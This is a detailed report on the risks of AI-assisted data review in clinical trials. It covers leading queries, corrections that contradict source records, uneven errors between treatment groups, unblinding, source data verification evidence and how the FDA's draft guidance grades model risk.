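Suppliers may use reviewers' decisions to improve the next version of a tool, as Pfizer did with its data managers' ratings. With the weak tool in the table, 230 of the 920 accepted suggestions are wrong. A new version that learned to reproduce all 920 would be right only 75 per cent of the time. If the supplier also tested it against accepted suggestions, the test would show no errors.

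In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in a widely used test of whether AI can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. The test's makers had used GPT-4 to extract the facts behind the answer key, and at least 27 per cent of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The team then trained one copy of a small language model on the original answers and another on answers that other AI agents had recalculated. On 50 disputed cases that physicians had solved, the first copy averaged 38.4 per cent and the second 51.9 per cent.

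The gap was 8.7 points on a larger set of cases, but for that set the team graded both copies against the new AI-derived answers. These answers were also not suggestions that a reviewer had approved, so the effect may differ in size in data review. The improved answers came from AI too, which suggests that the problem is less the use of AI-generated labels than treating them as settled. The agents never saw the original answers, and the physicians mostly saw neither set, to avoid anchoring.

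A sponsor or supplier can apply the same idea by recording how each decision was made. They can then test a new version of the AI on judgements that reviewers made before seeing its output, and on cases that a site resolved from its source records. Suggestions that someone merely accepted should be kept in a separate file, and the supplier should check a sample of them before training on the rest.

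## When an AI suggestion changes the recorded data

When a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion, the trial's data don't change until the site enters a new value. Whether the change improves the record depends on where that value comes from.

Participant 117's form gives the severity of the nausea as "mild", but the narrative describes severe nausea and a night in hospital. The site might reply that the coordinator typed the narrative from a phone call, and that the doctor who examined the participant graded the event as mild. That reply clarifies the record without changing the value. Alternatively, the coordinator might check the hospital notes, find that the doctor wrote "severe", and realise that she picked the wrong line in the list. Changing the entry would then be a correction, because the new value matches what the doctor observed at the time.

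The site might also change the grade for a bad reason. Perhaps the doctor did grade the event as mild, but the query implied that a night in hospital makes an event severe, and the site accepted this. The change then imposes an outside interpretation on the investigator's record without adding any new information about the participant. To the sponsor, it looks the same as a correction, because in both cases "mild" becomes "severe", the flag disappears and the query closes.

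The interpretation is also wrong, because a hospital admission makes an adverse event serious but not necessarily severe. For example, a participant can be admitted overnight with moderate nausea.

### Who may change a value

E6(R3) leaves these changes largely to the site. The table paraphrases the main provisions from the consolidated text that the European Medicines Agency published in July 2026.

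| Section of E6(R3) | Rule |
|---|---|
| 3.16.1(i) | The sponsor should not change data that the investigator or participants entered, unless the change is justified, agreed in advance by the investigator and documented |
| 3.16.1(j) | The sponsor should allow corrections that investigators or participants request, if they are justified and supported by source records from around the time of the original entry |
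| 4.2.4 | Corrections should be timely, justified, supported by source records from around that time, and attributed to the person or computerised system that made them |
| 2.12.6 | Data reported to the sponsor should match the source records, or the site should explain the discrepancy |

Section 4.2.4 allows for corrections by a computerised system, but each correction still needs a justification and a source record, and an AI system's confidence score is not a source record. Section 2.12.6 lets a site keep a value that looks odd and explain it.

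Similarly, under the agency inspectors' *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), the sponsor should not change entered data, automatically or manually, unless the investigator authorises the change. Under the same guideline, forms should not pre-fill editable fields. A query screen that opened with "severe" already in the severity box would go against the spirit of that rule, even if the coordinator still had to press "submit".

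As an exception, a sponsor's staff may make self-evident corrections under conventions that the site has on file. The examples in *Data Entry Processes* (2023), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's practice guide, are obvious spelling mistakes, unit conversions where the form gives the unit, and missing identifiers whose true value is obvious. Changing 184 to 148 is not self-evident, because only the nurse's note can confirm it. An advance agreement to accept any change an AI system rates as near certain would also be hard to defend, because the investigator would be agreeing to changes that nobody had yet described.

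Sponsors broke these rules well before they had AI. At a joint workshop, the US and British medicines regulators presented a case based on inspection findings (FDA/MHRA, 2018). A sponsor's data analysts had changed values where they thought it appropriate, based on earlier data from the site, and told the investigator afterwards by email. The audit trail showed that they made some changes before the site had replied, or before anyone had asked it. The workshop's model answer was that the investigator, not the analyst, should change the data. An AI system that infers a value from a participant's earlier readings would be using much the same method as those analysts.

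The same case shows why the source record has to date from around the time of the original entry. A patient with an infection visited a site on 5 December 2017, and the site recorded no symptoms. On 8 January the investigator entered three symptoms in the database, and five minutes later emailed the patient to ask what the symptoms had been. The patient replied on 12 January, and the investigator amended the entry within the hour. Even then, the database contained "conjunctivitis" where the patient had written about an itching eye, so a diagnosis had replaced a symptom. These symptoms contributed to the trial's primary outcome, and according to the workshop slides, the data were not reliable.

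Data that participants enter themselves are even harder to correct. If someone scores their pain as 9 out of 10 in an electronic diary and adds "good day today", an AI system might reasonably flag that they may have read the scale backwards. But the diary entry is the source record, so the site has no earlier note to check. Only the participant could confirm the intended score, and they may not remember it a week later.

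Query software can make it very easy to change data. In the trial described in *A multi-centered trial investigating gestational treatment with ursodeoxycholic acid compared to metformin*, site staff can answer a query and change the data in the same online form. A coordinator can therefore follow a suggestion without opening the notes.

Whether anyone reviews the site's answer depends on the type of query. In the trial software covered by Oracle's *Answering a query*, an automatic query counts as approved once the site has answered it. For a manual query, someone, typically the sponsor's data manager or medical monitor, has to approve the answer or reissue the query. A sponsor that sent AI-drafted queries as automatic ones would lose that review, though the review is a weak check if the reviewer already expected "severe". According to *Data Entry Processes*, the investigator also has to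 sign again after any change to signed data, but the signature helps only if the investigator notices what changed.

### Queries that contain their own answer

A leading query points the site towards a particular answer. *Data Entry Processes* warns against leading questions and forced responses because they can bias a study's results. *Edit Check Design Principles* (2023), another chapter of the same guide, applies the rule to both programmed messages and queries that people write. A query should identify the field, the value and any related values, and make clear how the site can resolve the problem without hinting at the answer. For example, if a blood pressure is out of range, the message should say so and ask the site to confirm or correct the reading. It should not give the expected range, because a coordinator who knows that the limit is 220 also knows which values will close the query.

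Participant 203 was in hospital overnight for planned knee surgery and had nausea recorded as "mild". That rating is right because the nausea neither caused nor prolonged the stay, but the AI system flags it as too low. The site's answer may depend on whether the query is worded in a leading way.

| Query to the site | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "The form gives the severity as mild, and the narrative mentions a night in hospital. Please check the source record, then confirm, correct or explain." | Nothing obvious, though any query tells the site that somebody has doubts |
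| "The participant was in hospital overnight. Should the severity be severe?" | Names one answer and leaves out "planned" |
| "Hospitalisation indicates a severe event. Please change the severity to severe." | States a false rule and gives an instruction |

The first query prompts the coordinator to reply that the stay was for planned surgery. A careful coordinator would give the same reply to the third, but a busy one may assume that the sponsor knows the grading rules better. Site staff are as prone to automation bias as the sponsor's reviewers, and they may not know that software wrote the query.

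Hospitals in the United States have argued over the same problem for years, because their specialists query doctors about diagnoses that affect what the hospital is paid. *Query Tip*, from the coding company HIA, quotes a professional guideline that says a query is leading if the health record doesn't support it or if it directs the doctor to a specific diagnosis. HIA adds that even a polite "Please document..." can be directive. In a *Q&A* from ACDIS, an association of hospital documentation specialists, a reader worried about a query that offered only "acute respiratory failure" and "other". Another ACDIS *Q&A* advises offering only choices that the patient's record supports, followed by options such as "other" and "unable to determine".

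If a trial query about severity lists options, it should list every grade in the order used on the form and leave room for an explanation. *From Opinions to Outcomes*, a guide to survey methods in critical care research, similarly recommends a standard order and balanced choices, and warns against framing a question around a suspected answer.

These are rules of practice, and direct evidence on how trial sites respond to leading queries is hard to find. The nearest evidence is about physicians who abandoned correct answers after an AI system showed them wrong ones, but they were solving cases rather than answering a sponsor. A sponsor could test the effect of leading queries using invented records and coordinators who aren't working on the trial. If coordinators changed a correct value after 10 per cent of neutral queries and 25 per cent of leading ones, about 100 queries of each kind would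 give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Without such a test, the share of queries that lead to a data change is easy to misread. If it rises from 49 to 80 per cent after an AI tool starts drafting the queries, the tool may be finding more real errors, or its wording may be leading sites to change correct values. Checking a sample of the changed values against the source records would distinguish between these explanations.

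Software can also screen drafts before a reviewer sees them. A simple program could hold back any query that contains "change to" or names a permitted value other than the one on the form. A person would have to check the queries it held back, because some would be good, such as one that quotes "severe nausea" from participant 117's narrative. The program would also miss a query that leads by omission but names only the value already on the form, such as "The participant was in hospital overnight. Is mild really correct?"

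### Consistent data can be wrong

Suppose 20 of the invented trial's 640 adverse events are recorded as "mild" but also list a hospital stay. In 12 of them the site picked the wrong severity, and in the other 8 the stay was for a planned procedure. If the sites receive neutral queries and check their records, they correct the 12 and explain the 8. All 20 severities are then right, although 8 records still look inconsistent. If the sites instead change all 20 severities in response to leading queries, no inconsistencies remain but 8 severities are wrong. A sponsor that judged the data by the number of inconsistencies would rate the second database higher, even though it is less accurate.

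The change to "severe" for Participant 203 could be wrong even if a complete audit trail records who made it, when and why, and the investigator signed it. In *Risk-based Clinical Data Management*, a draft chapter for the Society for Clinical Data Management, Nadolny, Celingant and colleagues (2025) distinguish data integrity, which means that people managed the data the right way, from data quality, which means that the data are reliable and fit for their purpose. They cite the British regulator's warning that controls for integrity do not necessarily guarantee quality.

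Correct changes can make a total less accurate if the AI system looks for errors in only one direction. Suppose sites recorded 20 severe events as mild and 20 mild events as severe. The trial's count of severe events is right because the errors cancel. A system that looks for hospital stays among events recorded as mild finds 15 of the underrated events and none of the overrated ones. The sites correct all 15, and the trial now reports 15 too many severe events. A sponsor that searches for underrated events should therefore also search for overrated ones, such as a "severe" headache that lasted ten minutes and needed no treatment.

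A plausible correction can also erase a real measurement. Suppose a trial drug dangerously lowers a participant's systolic pressure to 88 after it has been close to 180 throughout the trial. The reading looks like a typing error for 188. Changing it to 188 would raise the average of a 200-person drug group by only 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 mmHg, but it would do much more damage to the safety analysis. If the drug does this to 1 person in 100, the group contains about two such cases, and changing both readings would remove all evidence of the danger.

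Fadlallah points out that a suspicious value may be an error, a rare but valid signal or a convention that nobody wrote down, so changing a value requires stronger evidence than flagging it. The most cautious AI agents in that study made no unsafe or unnecessary changes, but there were also none before the study added the cautious policy, so the result doesn't show that the policy prevented any. The evidence the agents cited was also only weakly tied to their individual decisions, which is a reason not to treat a citation beside a suggested correction as proof.

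Judgements about what caused an adverse event need particular care. Purri and colleagues included wrong judgements of this kind among the errors they planted to test the Octozi platform. Some assessments that look wrong are real mistakes, such as blaming the drug for a rash that began before the first dose. In other cases the investigator suspects a side effect that nobody has reported yet. A system that relies on known side effects will tend to flag that suspicion, and if the site responds to the query by changing "related" to "unrelated", the trial loses the opinion of the person who examined the patient. A sponsor that disagrees with the investigator can record its own assessment in a separate field and leave the investigator's in place.

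### Errors that differ between treatment groups

Wrong corrections distort a comparison most when they affect one treatment group more than the other. A second hypothetical trial tests a drug meant to prevent hospital admissions for heart failure, with 500 participants each in the control and treated groups. In truth, 100 people in the control group and 80 in the treated group are admitted for heart failure, so the risks are 20 and 16 per cent. The risk ratio is 16 ÷ 20 = 0.80, and the risk difference is 4.0 percentage points.

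Now suppose AI-drafted queries lead sites to reclassify some of these admissions, so that genuine events drop out of the count.

| | Events, control | Events, treated | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 4.0 points |
| 5% removed from both groups | 95 | 76 | 0.80 | 3.8 points |
| 5% removed from control, 15% from treated | 95 | 68 | 0.72 | 5.4 points |
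| 15% removed from control, 5% from treated | 85 | 76 | 0.89 | 1.8 points |

The risk ratio follows a simple formula:

observed ratio = true ratio × (1 − share removed, treated) ÷ (1 − share removed, control)

When the two shares are equal, the ratio doesn't change. The risk difference still shrinks, so doctors would appear to need to treat about 26 people to prevent one admission, when the true figure is 25. False events do change the ratio. Adding 10 to each group gives 110 events against 90, a ratio of 0.82, which makes the drug look slightly weaker than it is.

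When the shares differ, the ratio changes, and a few records can be enough to change the trial's result. In the third row, sites wrongly removed 5 events from the control group and 12 from the treated group. With the true counts, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time if the drug had no effect. With the altered counts, the p-value is about 0.02. Most trials use 0.05 as the threshold for significance, so 17 wrong changes among 1,000 participants would turn an inconclusive result into an apparent success.

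Error rates of around 5 per cent are plausible. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a cancer trial in which quality control of the key data found 36 errors in 7,686 data points, or 0.47 per cent. But 30 of those errors concerned the reporting of serious adverse events, equal to 5 per cent of the trial's 571 such events. These were reporting errors, not events that AI had removed, so they are only a guide to how large the error rate might be.

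### How a system can treat the groups differently without knowing who is in them

An AI system can produce the uneven pattern without knowing who received the drug, if the drug has visible side effects.

Suppose the drug in the heart failure trial often causes swollen ankles, which are also a symptom of heart failure. When someone with a history of swelling is admitted to hospital breathless and with swollen legs, the system may treat the swelling as a known side effect and send the site a query about whether heart failure was the reason for the admission. Suppose these queries lead sites to remove half of the genuine heart failure admissions among people with earlier swelling, and none among anyone else.

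| | Control | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine admissions | 100 | 80 |
| Of these, in people with earlier swelling | 10 | 24 |
| Wrongly removed (half) | 5 | 12 |
| Share of all genuine admissions removed | 5% | 15% |

The system applied the same rule to everyone with swelling and received no treatment codes. The treated group lost a larger share of its events because more of its members had swollen ankles.

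Octozi's platform has both of the features that could lead to this mistake, though that doesn't mean it would make it. According to Purri and colleagues, it looks at weight gain, swelling and a blood marker of heart strain together as a sign of possible heart failure, which should help it recognise real cases. It also uses drug labels and distinguishes expected changes from suspicious ones. Their test with planted errors can't show whether wrong suggestions would affect two treatment groups equally.

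Side effects can also threaten blinding. If 30 per cent of the treated group and 10 per cent of an equally large control group have swollen ankles, three-quarters of the people with swelling are on the drug. For someone who also has a laboratory change that is four times as common with the drug and otherwise unrelated to swelling, the probability of being on the drug rises to 92 per cent. An experienced medical monitor could make the same guess about a few memorable participants, but an AI system could make it for all 1,000 and write "Swelling is probably due to the study drug." A reviewer who reads that explanation has a good idea of the participant's treatment before judging the next query.

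Section 4.1 of E6(R3) requires sponsors to protect blinding when designing systems, managing user accounts, transferring data and reviewing the database before unblinding. Sponsor staff and contractors who deal with sites, even indirectly, should not have access to unblinding information unless the trial's design justifies it. The section mostly covers access. A guess about treatment based on swollen ankles is not access in the ordinary sense, but it can influence a reviewer in the same way, so a sponsor should include it in the assessment of unblinding risks that section 4.1.4 calls for.

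A system that combines data from several sources could also leak treatments more directly, if it receives the results of tests for the drug in participants' blood or the medicine's shipping records. Under the agency's guideline on computerised systems, audit trails visible to blinded users must not reveal treatments. The same should apply to an AI system's explanations, draft queries and logs, since any of them may include data the system read.

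### Limiting what the system sees and checking what changed

The first precaution is to restrict the inputs. The sponsor can withhold treatment codes, drug levels and shipping records entirely with little loss to the review. The decision is harder for side effects, because a system without data on ankle swelling can't find errors in how sites recorded it. The sponsor can also leave out the study drug's label and name, so that the system is less likely to dismiss events as side effects. This helps only partly with a general-purpose language model, which may identify the drug from the protocol and have learned its effects in training.

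Restricting the AI's output may work better for the few records that decide the result. The system could flag an admission for heart failure without proposing another diagnosis, and the query could be an open question, such as what reason for admission is given in the discharge letter. The site would then have to open the letter to answer.

Someone should also compare the changed values with the source records. Doing this for a whole trial takes a long time. In ICON6, the checks took an average of 1.2 days for each of 486 patients, and the notes of 12 patients could not be found. Checking only the changed values takes far less time. If AI-drafted queries led sites to alter 60 admissions in the heart failure trial, a monitor could check all 60. The monitor should read the hospital notes before seeing the AI suggestion, for the same reason that reviewers should make their own judgment first.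 This check catches changes that contradict the notes, but it can't help where the notes are wrong or lack the relevant information.

A blinded team can't tell whether wrong changes affect one treatment group more than another. To check, the sponsor needs someone outside the trial team who holds the treatment codes, such as the statistician who prepares reports for the independent safety committee. Before database lock, this person can count the events that sites changed after an AI-drafted query, note the direction of each change, and compare the share of events changed in each group. Shares matter more than counts because a drug with side effects produces more adverse events, and therefore more corrections, even when every correction is right.

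A difference in shares is only a warning, since one group may have had more errors. A better comparison uses the results of the source check. Blinded monitors first decide which changes were wrong, and the unblinded statistician then sorts those decisions by group.

In the example, the statistician would find 5 wrong removals among 100 admissions in one group and 12 among 80 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2 to 4 per cent of the time, depending on the test, so the comparison would only just detect it. With 5 and 8 wrong removals, the gap could easily be due to chance, but the risk ratio would still have moved from 0.80 to 0.76. The sites should therefore restore all events known to be wrongly removed, in either group, even if the comparison shows no clear difference.

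The statistician also has to be careful when reporting a problem. A request to recheck the records of 24 named participants with swollen ankles could reveal to the trial team who is taking the drug. Asking for a recheck of every admission that changed after an AI-drafted query, in both groups, would reveal nothing about any individual.

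## How much the AI's influence matters to the trial's results

An error is material if it could change a conclusion about a treatment's safety or efficacy. As trials A and B showed, whether errors are material is a separate question from how often they occur. An AI system's influence on data review matters to the results only if it leaves material errors in the data, adds new ones or removes some that people would have missed.

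In the invented blood pressure trial, errors in as few as five of the 200,000 values (0.0025 per cent) could change the result. Suppose the drug group's average at week 12 is 3 mmHg lower than the placebo group's. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 12, the standard error of the difference (its typical variation by chance) is √(2 × 12² ÷ 200) = 1.2 mmHg. The p-value is about 0.01, so the result is statistically significant. If sites had recorded five of the placebo group's readings 30 mmHg too low, the difference would shrink to 2.25 mmHg and the p-value would rise above 0.05.

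The number of errors needed to make a result non-significant depends on how clear the result is. If the difference were 6 mmHg, it would take more than 20 such errors. But a blinded team doesn't know the size of the difference when it makes the readiness decision, so it has to judge whether errors matter from their type and the data field they affect.

### Trials analysed before and after checking

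Most data errors probably don't affect a trial's conclusions. One reason is that random errors cause almost no bias in the results of randomised trials that are large enough, according to *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*. Suppose 1 per cent of the week-12 readings in both groups are wrong by 30 mmHg, half of them too high and half too low. The errors cancel on average, and the standard error rises only from 1.20 to 1.24 mmHg. The sponsor could make up the lost precision by recruiting about 6 per cent more participants.

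Two research teams have tested this on real trials by analysing the data before and after checking them against the source records, a process called source data verification. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, studied a trial of 533 people with advanced cancer at 75 British centres. Monitors checked all the important data for every patient, and the team entered the verified data in a separate database. The second team verified the data from the ICON6 ovarian cancer trial after presenting its first results, because the drug's manufacturer wanted to apply for a licence.

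| Trial and outcome | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tudur Smith: survival | Hazard ratio | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Tudur Smith: time to progression or death | Hazard ratio | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Tudur Smith: tumour response | Odds ratio | 2.45 | 1.67 |
| ICON6: time to progression or death | Hazard ratio | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A hazard ratio compares how fast events such as deaths occur in two groups. Values above 1 favour the new treatment in the first trial, and values below 1 favour it in ICON6.

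Three of the four results barely changed, although the checks found many errors. In the first trial, verification found 29 deaths missing from the original database and 13 conflicting dates of death, two of which differed by a year. For a quarter of the patients, the two databases gave different times to progression or death, yet the hazard ratio changed by only 0.01. In ICON6, monitors raised 3,253 queries. According to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, this work was the trial team's main task for two years and was hard to justify.

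Ordinary review also changes only a small share of the data. *The adoption of risk-based CDM approaches* (Célingant, Cesario and Nadolny, 2022) cites an analysis by the industry group TransCelerate in which 3.7 per cent of values changed after the first entry. Source data verification accounted for 1.1 percentage points of this and other review for 2.6. In a 2021 article by Stokman and colleagues, which the paper also cites, queries concerned 3.9 per cent of values and led to changes in 1.7 per cent of all values, a little under half of those queried.

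Bioforum's *The Cost of Queries, Reduce the Burden, Risk based Data Management* (2020), a blog post from a company that sells data management services, describes what appears to be the same research. The research covered 20 phase III trials with almost 50 million data points and about 2 million queries. Each query cost between $28 and $225, and Bioforum gives a total of $2.7 million to $22 million. This must be the cost per trial, because 2 million queries at $28 each would cost $56 million.

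The figure for medical reviewers' queries alone is less certain. Purri and colleagues cite Stokman's article in one place for the claim that 51 per cent of these queries are accurate, and in another for the claim that 51 per cent lead to no change. Their cost estimate fits the first claim, since it counts 2,526 of 5,154 queries (49 per cent) as false. The two versions differ by only two percentage points, so the discrepancy has little effect on the argument. A query that leads to no change may still have been worth sending if the site confirmed that a surprising value was correct. Neither version shows how many of the changes were material.

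If thorough checking usually doesn't change a trial's conclusions, then an AI tool that misses some errors usually won't change them either. By the same reasoning, a tool that finds more errors will often save time and money without making the conclusions more accurate.

### Where the averages mislead

The tumour response result in the first trial is an exception. Before verification, the odds of a response were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment. Afterwards they were 1.67 times as high, and the p-value had risen from 0.0003 to 0.03. Both analyses favoured the new treatment, but a doctor weighing its benefits against its side effects would have seen a much larger benefit in the first.

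Tudur Smith and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in which CT scans the two databases contained and how those scans were classified. Verification found 125 scans that were not in the original database and missed 35 that were. Of the 460 scans classified in both databases, 62 were classified differently. A register can confirm a death, whereas measuring a tumour involves judgement. Severity grades for adverse events are more like tumour measurements than deaths.

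The survival result also depended partly on how evenly the missing deaths were split between the groups. Of the 29 missing deaths, 15 were in the control group and 14 in the experimental group. If all 29 had been missing from one group, its death count would have been about 12 per cent too low. If we treat the hazard ratio as a simple ratio of deaths, it would have moved from 1.18 to roughly 1.04 or 1.33, depending on the group. At 1.04, the treatment would seem to have almost no benefit, while 1.33 would look like strong evidence that it prolongs life.

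In ICON6, the team's decision that the data needed more verification changed the main measure it reported. Under the statistical plan, the main result would be the hazard ratio unless that ratio seemed to vary over time, in which case it would be the difference in average time without progression, up to a fixed limit. A test for variation gave a p-value of 0.024 on the original data and 0.062 on the verified data, so the team switched from the difference in average time to the hazard ratio, although the drug looked equally good on either measure.

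The ICON6 safety data changed more. In both phases of treatment, verification raised the worst recorded grade of high blood pressure for 12 per cent of patients and lowered it for none. Most of the changes came from readings in the hospital notes that sites had not reported as adverse events. The grading scale had changed during the trial, and some doctors still used the old one, under which a single high reading didn't count. The ICON6 verification study found no sign that this affected one treatment group more than another. But one shared misunderstanding can produce many errors in the same direction, even in a trial with few errors in its key data.

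A low overall rate of changes or errors can hide a bad site. The rate of changes also differs between types of trial. Nadolny and colleagues reported that verification changed a median of 2.7 per cent of the data in cancer trials and 0.5 per cent in studies of how the body absorbs and clears a drug.

Some unreliable data match the source records because the records themselves are wrong. Célingant and colleagues give the example of a site that copies a patient's vital signs from one visit to the next instead of measuring them. In the Second European Stroke Prevention Study, which Tudur Smith and colleagues mention, one site fabricated data on 438 patients. Monitors who visited the site failed to notice, and central checks of the data detected the problem first. A sponsor that finds such a site has to decide whether to exclude its participants from the analysis, which can reduce the trial's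 statistical power, or keep them and include invented results in the comparison.

The before-and-after studies can't rule out material errors that verification missed. A review of the research, *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, found no absolute measure of how accurate verification is. In the trial that Tudur Smith and colleagues studied, verification missed four ineligible patients whom the original checks had identified. Counting every change made during verification can also overstate its effect, because sites correct data for other reasons at the same time. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* needed queries, audit logs and visit reports to work out which changes to the primary outcome came from verification.

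These studies are also less reassuring about AI than about typing mistakes. Tudur Smith and colleagues found no systematic pattern in the discrepancies, as one would expect when staff at 75 centres each make their own mistakes. An AI system applies the same model to every site, so if it misreads one kind of record, it can repeat the mistake throughout the trial, much as the doctors in ICON6 did with the old grading scale. Neither study tested AI errors. They give good reason to think that scattered errors an AI tool misses will have little effect on a trial's results, but much weaker reason to think so about errors the tool repeats.

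### How the FDA would grade an AI model's risk

A sponsor therefore needs a way to pick out the uses of AI that deserve close scrutiny. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January of that year, offers one. It has seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence people will use alongside it.
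3. Assess the model's risk.
4. Plan how to establish that its outputs are credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The third step combines two ratings to assess risk. Model influence is the weight of the AI's evidence relative to the other evidence used to answer the question. Decision consequence is how severe and how likely a bad outcome would be if the answer were wrong. A sponsor rates the two separately, and the risk rises with either.

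The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after each dose. In a new trial, an AI model alone decides who is at low enough risk to go home after dosing. The model's influence is high because no other evidence informs the decision. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because someone could have the reaction without proper treatment nearby, so the model's risk is high.

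Drug B is an injectable in multidose vials. An AI system checks images of every vial for the right volume. The consequence of a wrong answer is again high, because a badly filled vial can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample of vials from each batch. This independent check lowers the AI's influence, so the risk is medium.

The sampling gives the manufacturer another way to find out that something is wrong, but it doesn't make a wrongly filled vial any less harmful. The FDA defines model risk as the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision with a bad outcome, so even a very accurate model is rated high risk if a serious decision depends on it alone.

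The guidance was still a draft on 30 June 2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page. It is non-binding and labeled "Not for Implementation", so a sponsor can use it as a method but can't claim to comply with it. In January 2026, the FDA also published ten guiding principles for AI in drug development, written with the European Medicines Agency.

### Whether AI data review falls within the draft

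The draft's examples of AI uses don't include data review, but the FDA presents the list as open-ended. A sponsor therefore has to check the draft's scope to decide whether it applies.

The draft's definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Tools that flag or rank records easily meet this definition, because a flag is a prediction that a record may be wrong and a ranking is a recommendation about what to read. The draft also covers the relevant stage of a drug's development, since it includes clinical trials and excludes only drug discovery.

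The harder condition is that the model must produce "information or data intended to support regulatory decision-making" about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. On a narrow reading, a flag does not meet this condition, because it is a note to the sponsor's own staff and the data that support the decision come from sites. On a broader reading, flags support the decision indirectly, because the sponsor uses them to produce the dataset the FDA will rely on.

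The broader reading fits the draft better because the FDA's main exclusion is conditional. It covers AI used for operational efficiency, such as internal workflows and resource allocation, but only where the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. The FDA would have had no reason to add that condition if operational uses could never fall within the draft. The exclusion therefore covers a program that assigns queries to whichever data manager is free, but not one that determines which errors in the primary outcome anyone finds, even if the sponsor calls it a workflow tool.

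This is still an inference from the wording. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about scope to ask early, and a sponsor that plans to rely heavily on AI review has good reason to ask.

Having a person make every decision does not affect whether the draft applies. It lowers the model's influence only if the person brings other evidence. In the vial example, that evidence is a direct measurement of the volume, and an inspector who just approved the AI's verdicts would add none. Similarly, a reviewer who compares a blood pressure reading with the nurse's note brings new evidence, while one who accepts the AI's explanation of why the reading looks right does not.

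The flags and rankings can influence regulatory decisions even though sponsors never submit them to the FDA, because the draft's definition of regulatory decision-making includes actions that sponsors take under the FDA's authority, as well as the agency's own rulings. In the FDA's two examples, one model helps a factory decide which vials to release and the other determines who stays in hospital. Neither model's job is to write something for the agency. The draft also notes that companies monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale keep some documents in their own files and show them to the FDA only on request. The flags can also affect the data that the FDA receives. If a tool fails to flag a wrong blood pressure reading and nobody else finds it, the wrong value goes to the FDA.

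Under the draft, the effort required depends on the risk. This is a fairly good answer to sponsors who might also complain that this reading would create too much paperwork for harmless tools. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models. For high-risk models, it may ask for a full description of the model, its training data and its testing, and it expects stricter performance targets.

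### Three uses, graded

The grade depends heavily on how the sponsor words the question in the first step. Suppose an AI system ranks the week-12 blood pressures for review. If the question is "Which readings should we look at first?", a wrong answer only puts the list in the wrong order. If it is "Which readings can we leave unchecked?", a wrong answer can leave a false primary outcome in the analysis. The second question describes the AI's role more accurately if reviewers will never reach the bottom of the list. In its question about Drug A, the FDA likewise asks which participants "do not need inpatient monitoring" rather than what their risk scores are.

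The table applies the FDA's two ratings to three uses in the blood pressure trial. The grades are a judgement, and the FDA expects sponsors to discuss their own grades with it.

| Use of AI | Influence | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting standard names for participants' other drugs, with a coder approving each match | Low | Low | Low |
| Drafting queries about adverse events that a medical monitor has already read and decided to query | Low | High | Medium |
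| Ranking the 400 week-12 blood pressures, with reviewers checking only the top 100 | High | High | High |

An AI can help standardise drug names by suggesting a match for what a site has written. If a site writes "metoprol 50 mg", the AI should suggest metoprolol, which lowers blood pressure, but it could suggest metoclopramide, which treats nausea. The coder can see the site's own words beside the suggestion, and those words stay in the database, so someone can correct a mistake later. For most drugs, a mistake wouldn't change any of the trial's conclusions. A modest test would be enough, for example on 300 names that coders had already matched without seeing the AI's suggestions.

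The consequence is higher for drugs that affect the primary outcome. A participant who starts taking metoprolol in week 8 may have a lower blood pressure reading in week 12 whether or not the trial drug works. If the analysis treats such participants differently, a wrong drug name could put someone in the wrong category. The risk for those drugs is medium, even with a careful coder. The sponsor should report the AI's accuracy on them separately, and someone should search the sites' original text for blood pressure drugs, because searching only the standardised names would miss any that were coded under the wrong name.

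**Drafting adverse event queries.** The consequence of an error is high because a site that wrongly downgrades or removes an event may hide a harm caused by the drug. The AI's influence is low only under the conditions in the table. Under those conditions, the medical monitor has read the narrative and decided to send a query, so the AI affects only the wording, and the site answers from its own notes. This resembles the vial example, with the hospital notes in place of the measured sample.

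The sponsor should have evidence that the wording of the AI's draft queries doesn't push sites towards an answer. People who don't know which drafts came from the AI could rate a sample for leading language. During the trial, monitors could check values changed after a query against the source records, and someone outside the blinded team could compare wrong changes between the treatment groups. If the software sent its drafts without review, or also chose which events to query, its influence and the risk would both be high. A change in settings could move a tool from one grade to the other, so the sponsor should repeat the assessment whenever the workflow changes.

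If an AI ranks the blood pressure readings that form a trial's primary outcome, and people check only the top 100, the ranking is the only evidence that the other 300 are right. The sponsor would need strong evidence that the AI puts nearly all wrong readings in the top 100. To get it, the sponsor would have to test the AI on known blood pressure errors at different types of site, against a target set in advance. The sponsor should also discuss the plan with the FDA before the trial relies on it.

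Checking a random sample of the other 300 readings would lower the AI's influence, but perhaps not by much. In the example at the start, five errors were enough to make the result non-significant. If five of the 300 readings were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain none of them about a third of the time. Sampling works better for vials if a faulty machine misfills many of them, because even a small sample will probably include at least one of those vials.

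Checking all 400 readings, as suggested earlier, would take about 33 hours at five minutes each. The AI would then determine only the order in which the monitors check them, so its influence would be low. The consequence of a wrong primary outcome would still be high, so the risk would be medium.

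## What must be recorded, validated and answered for

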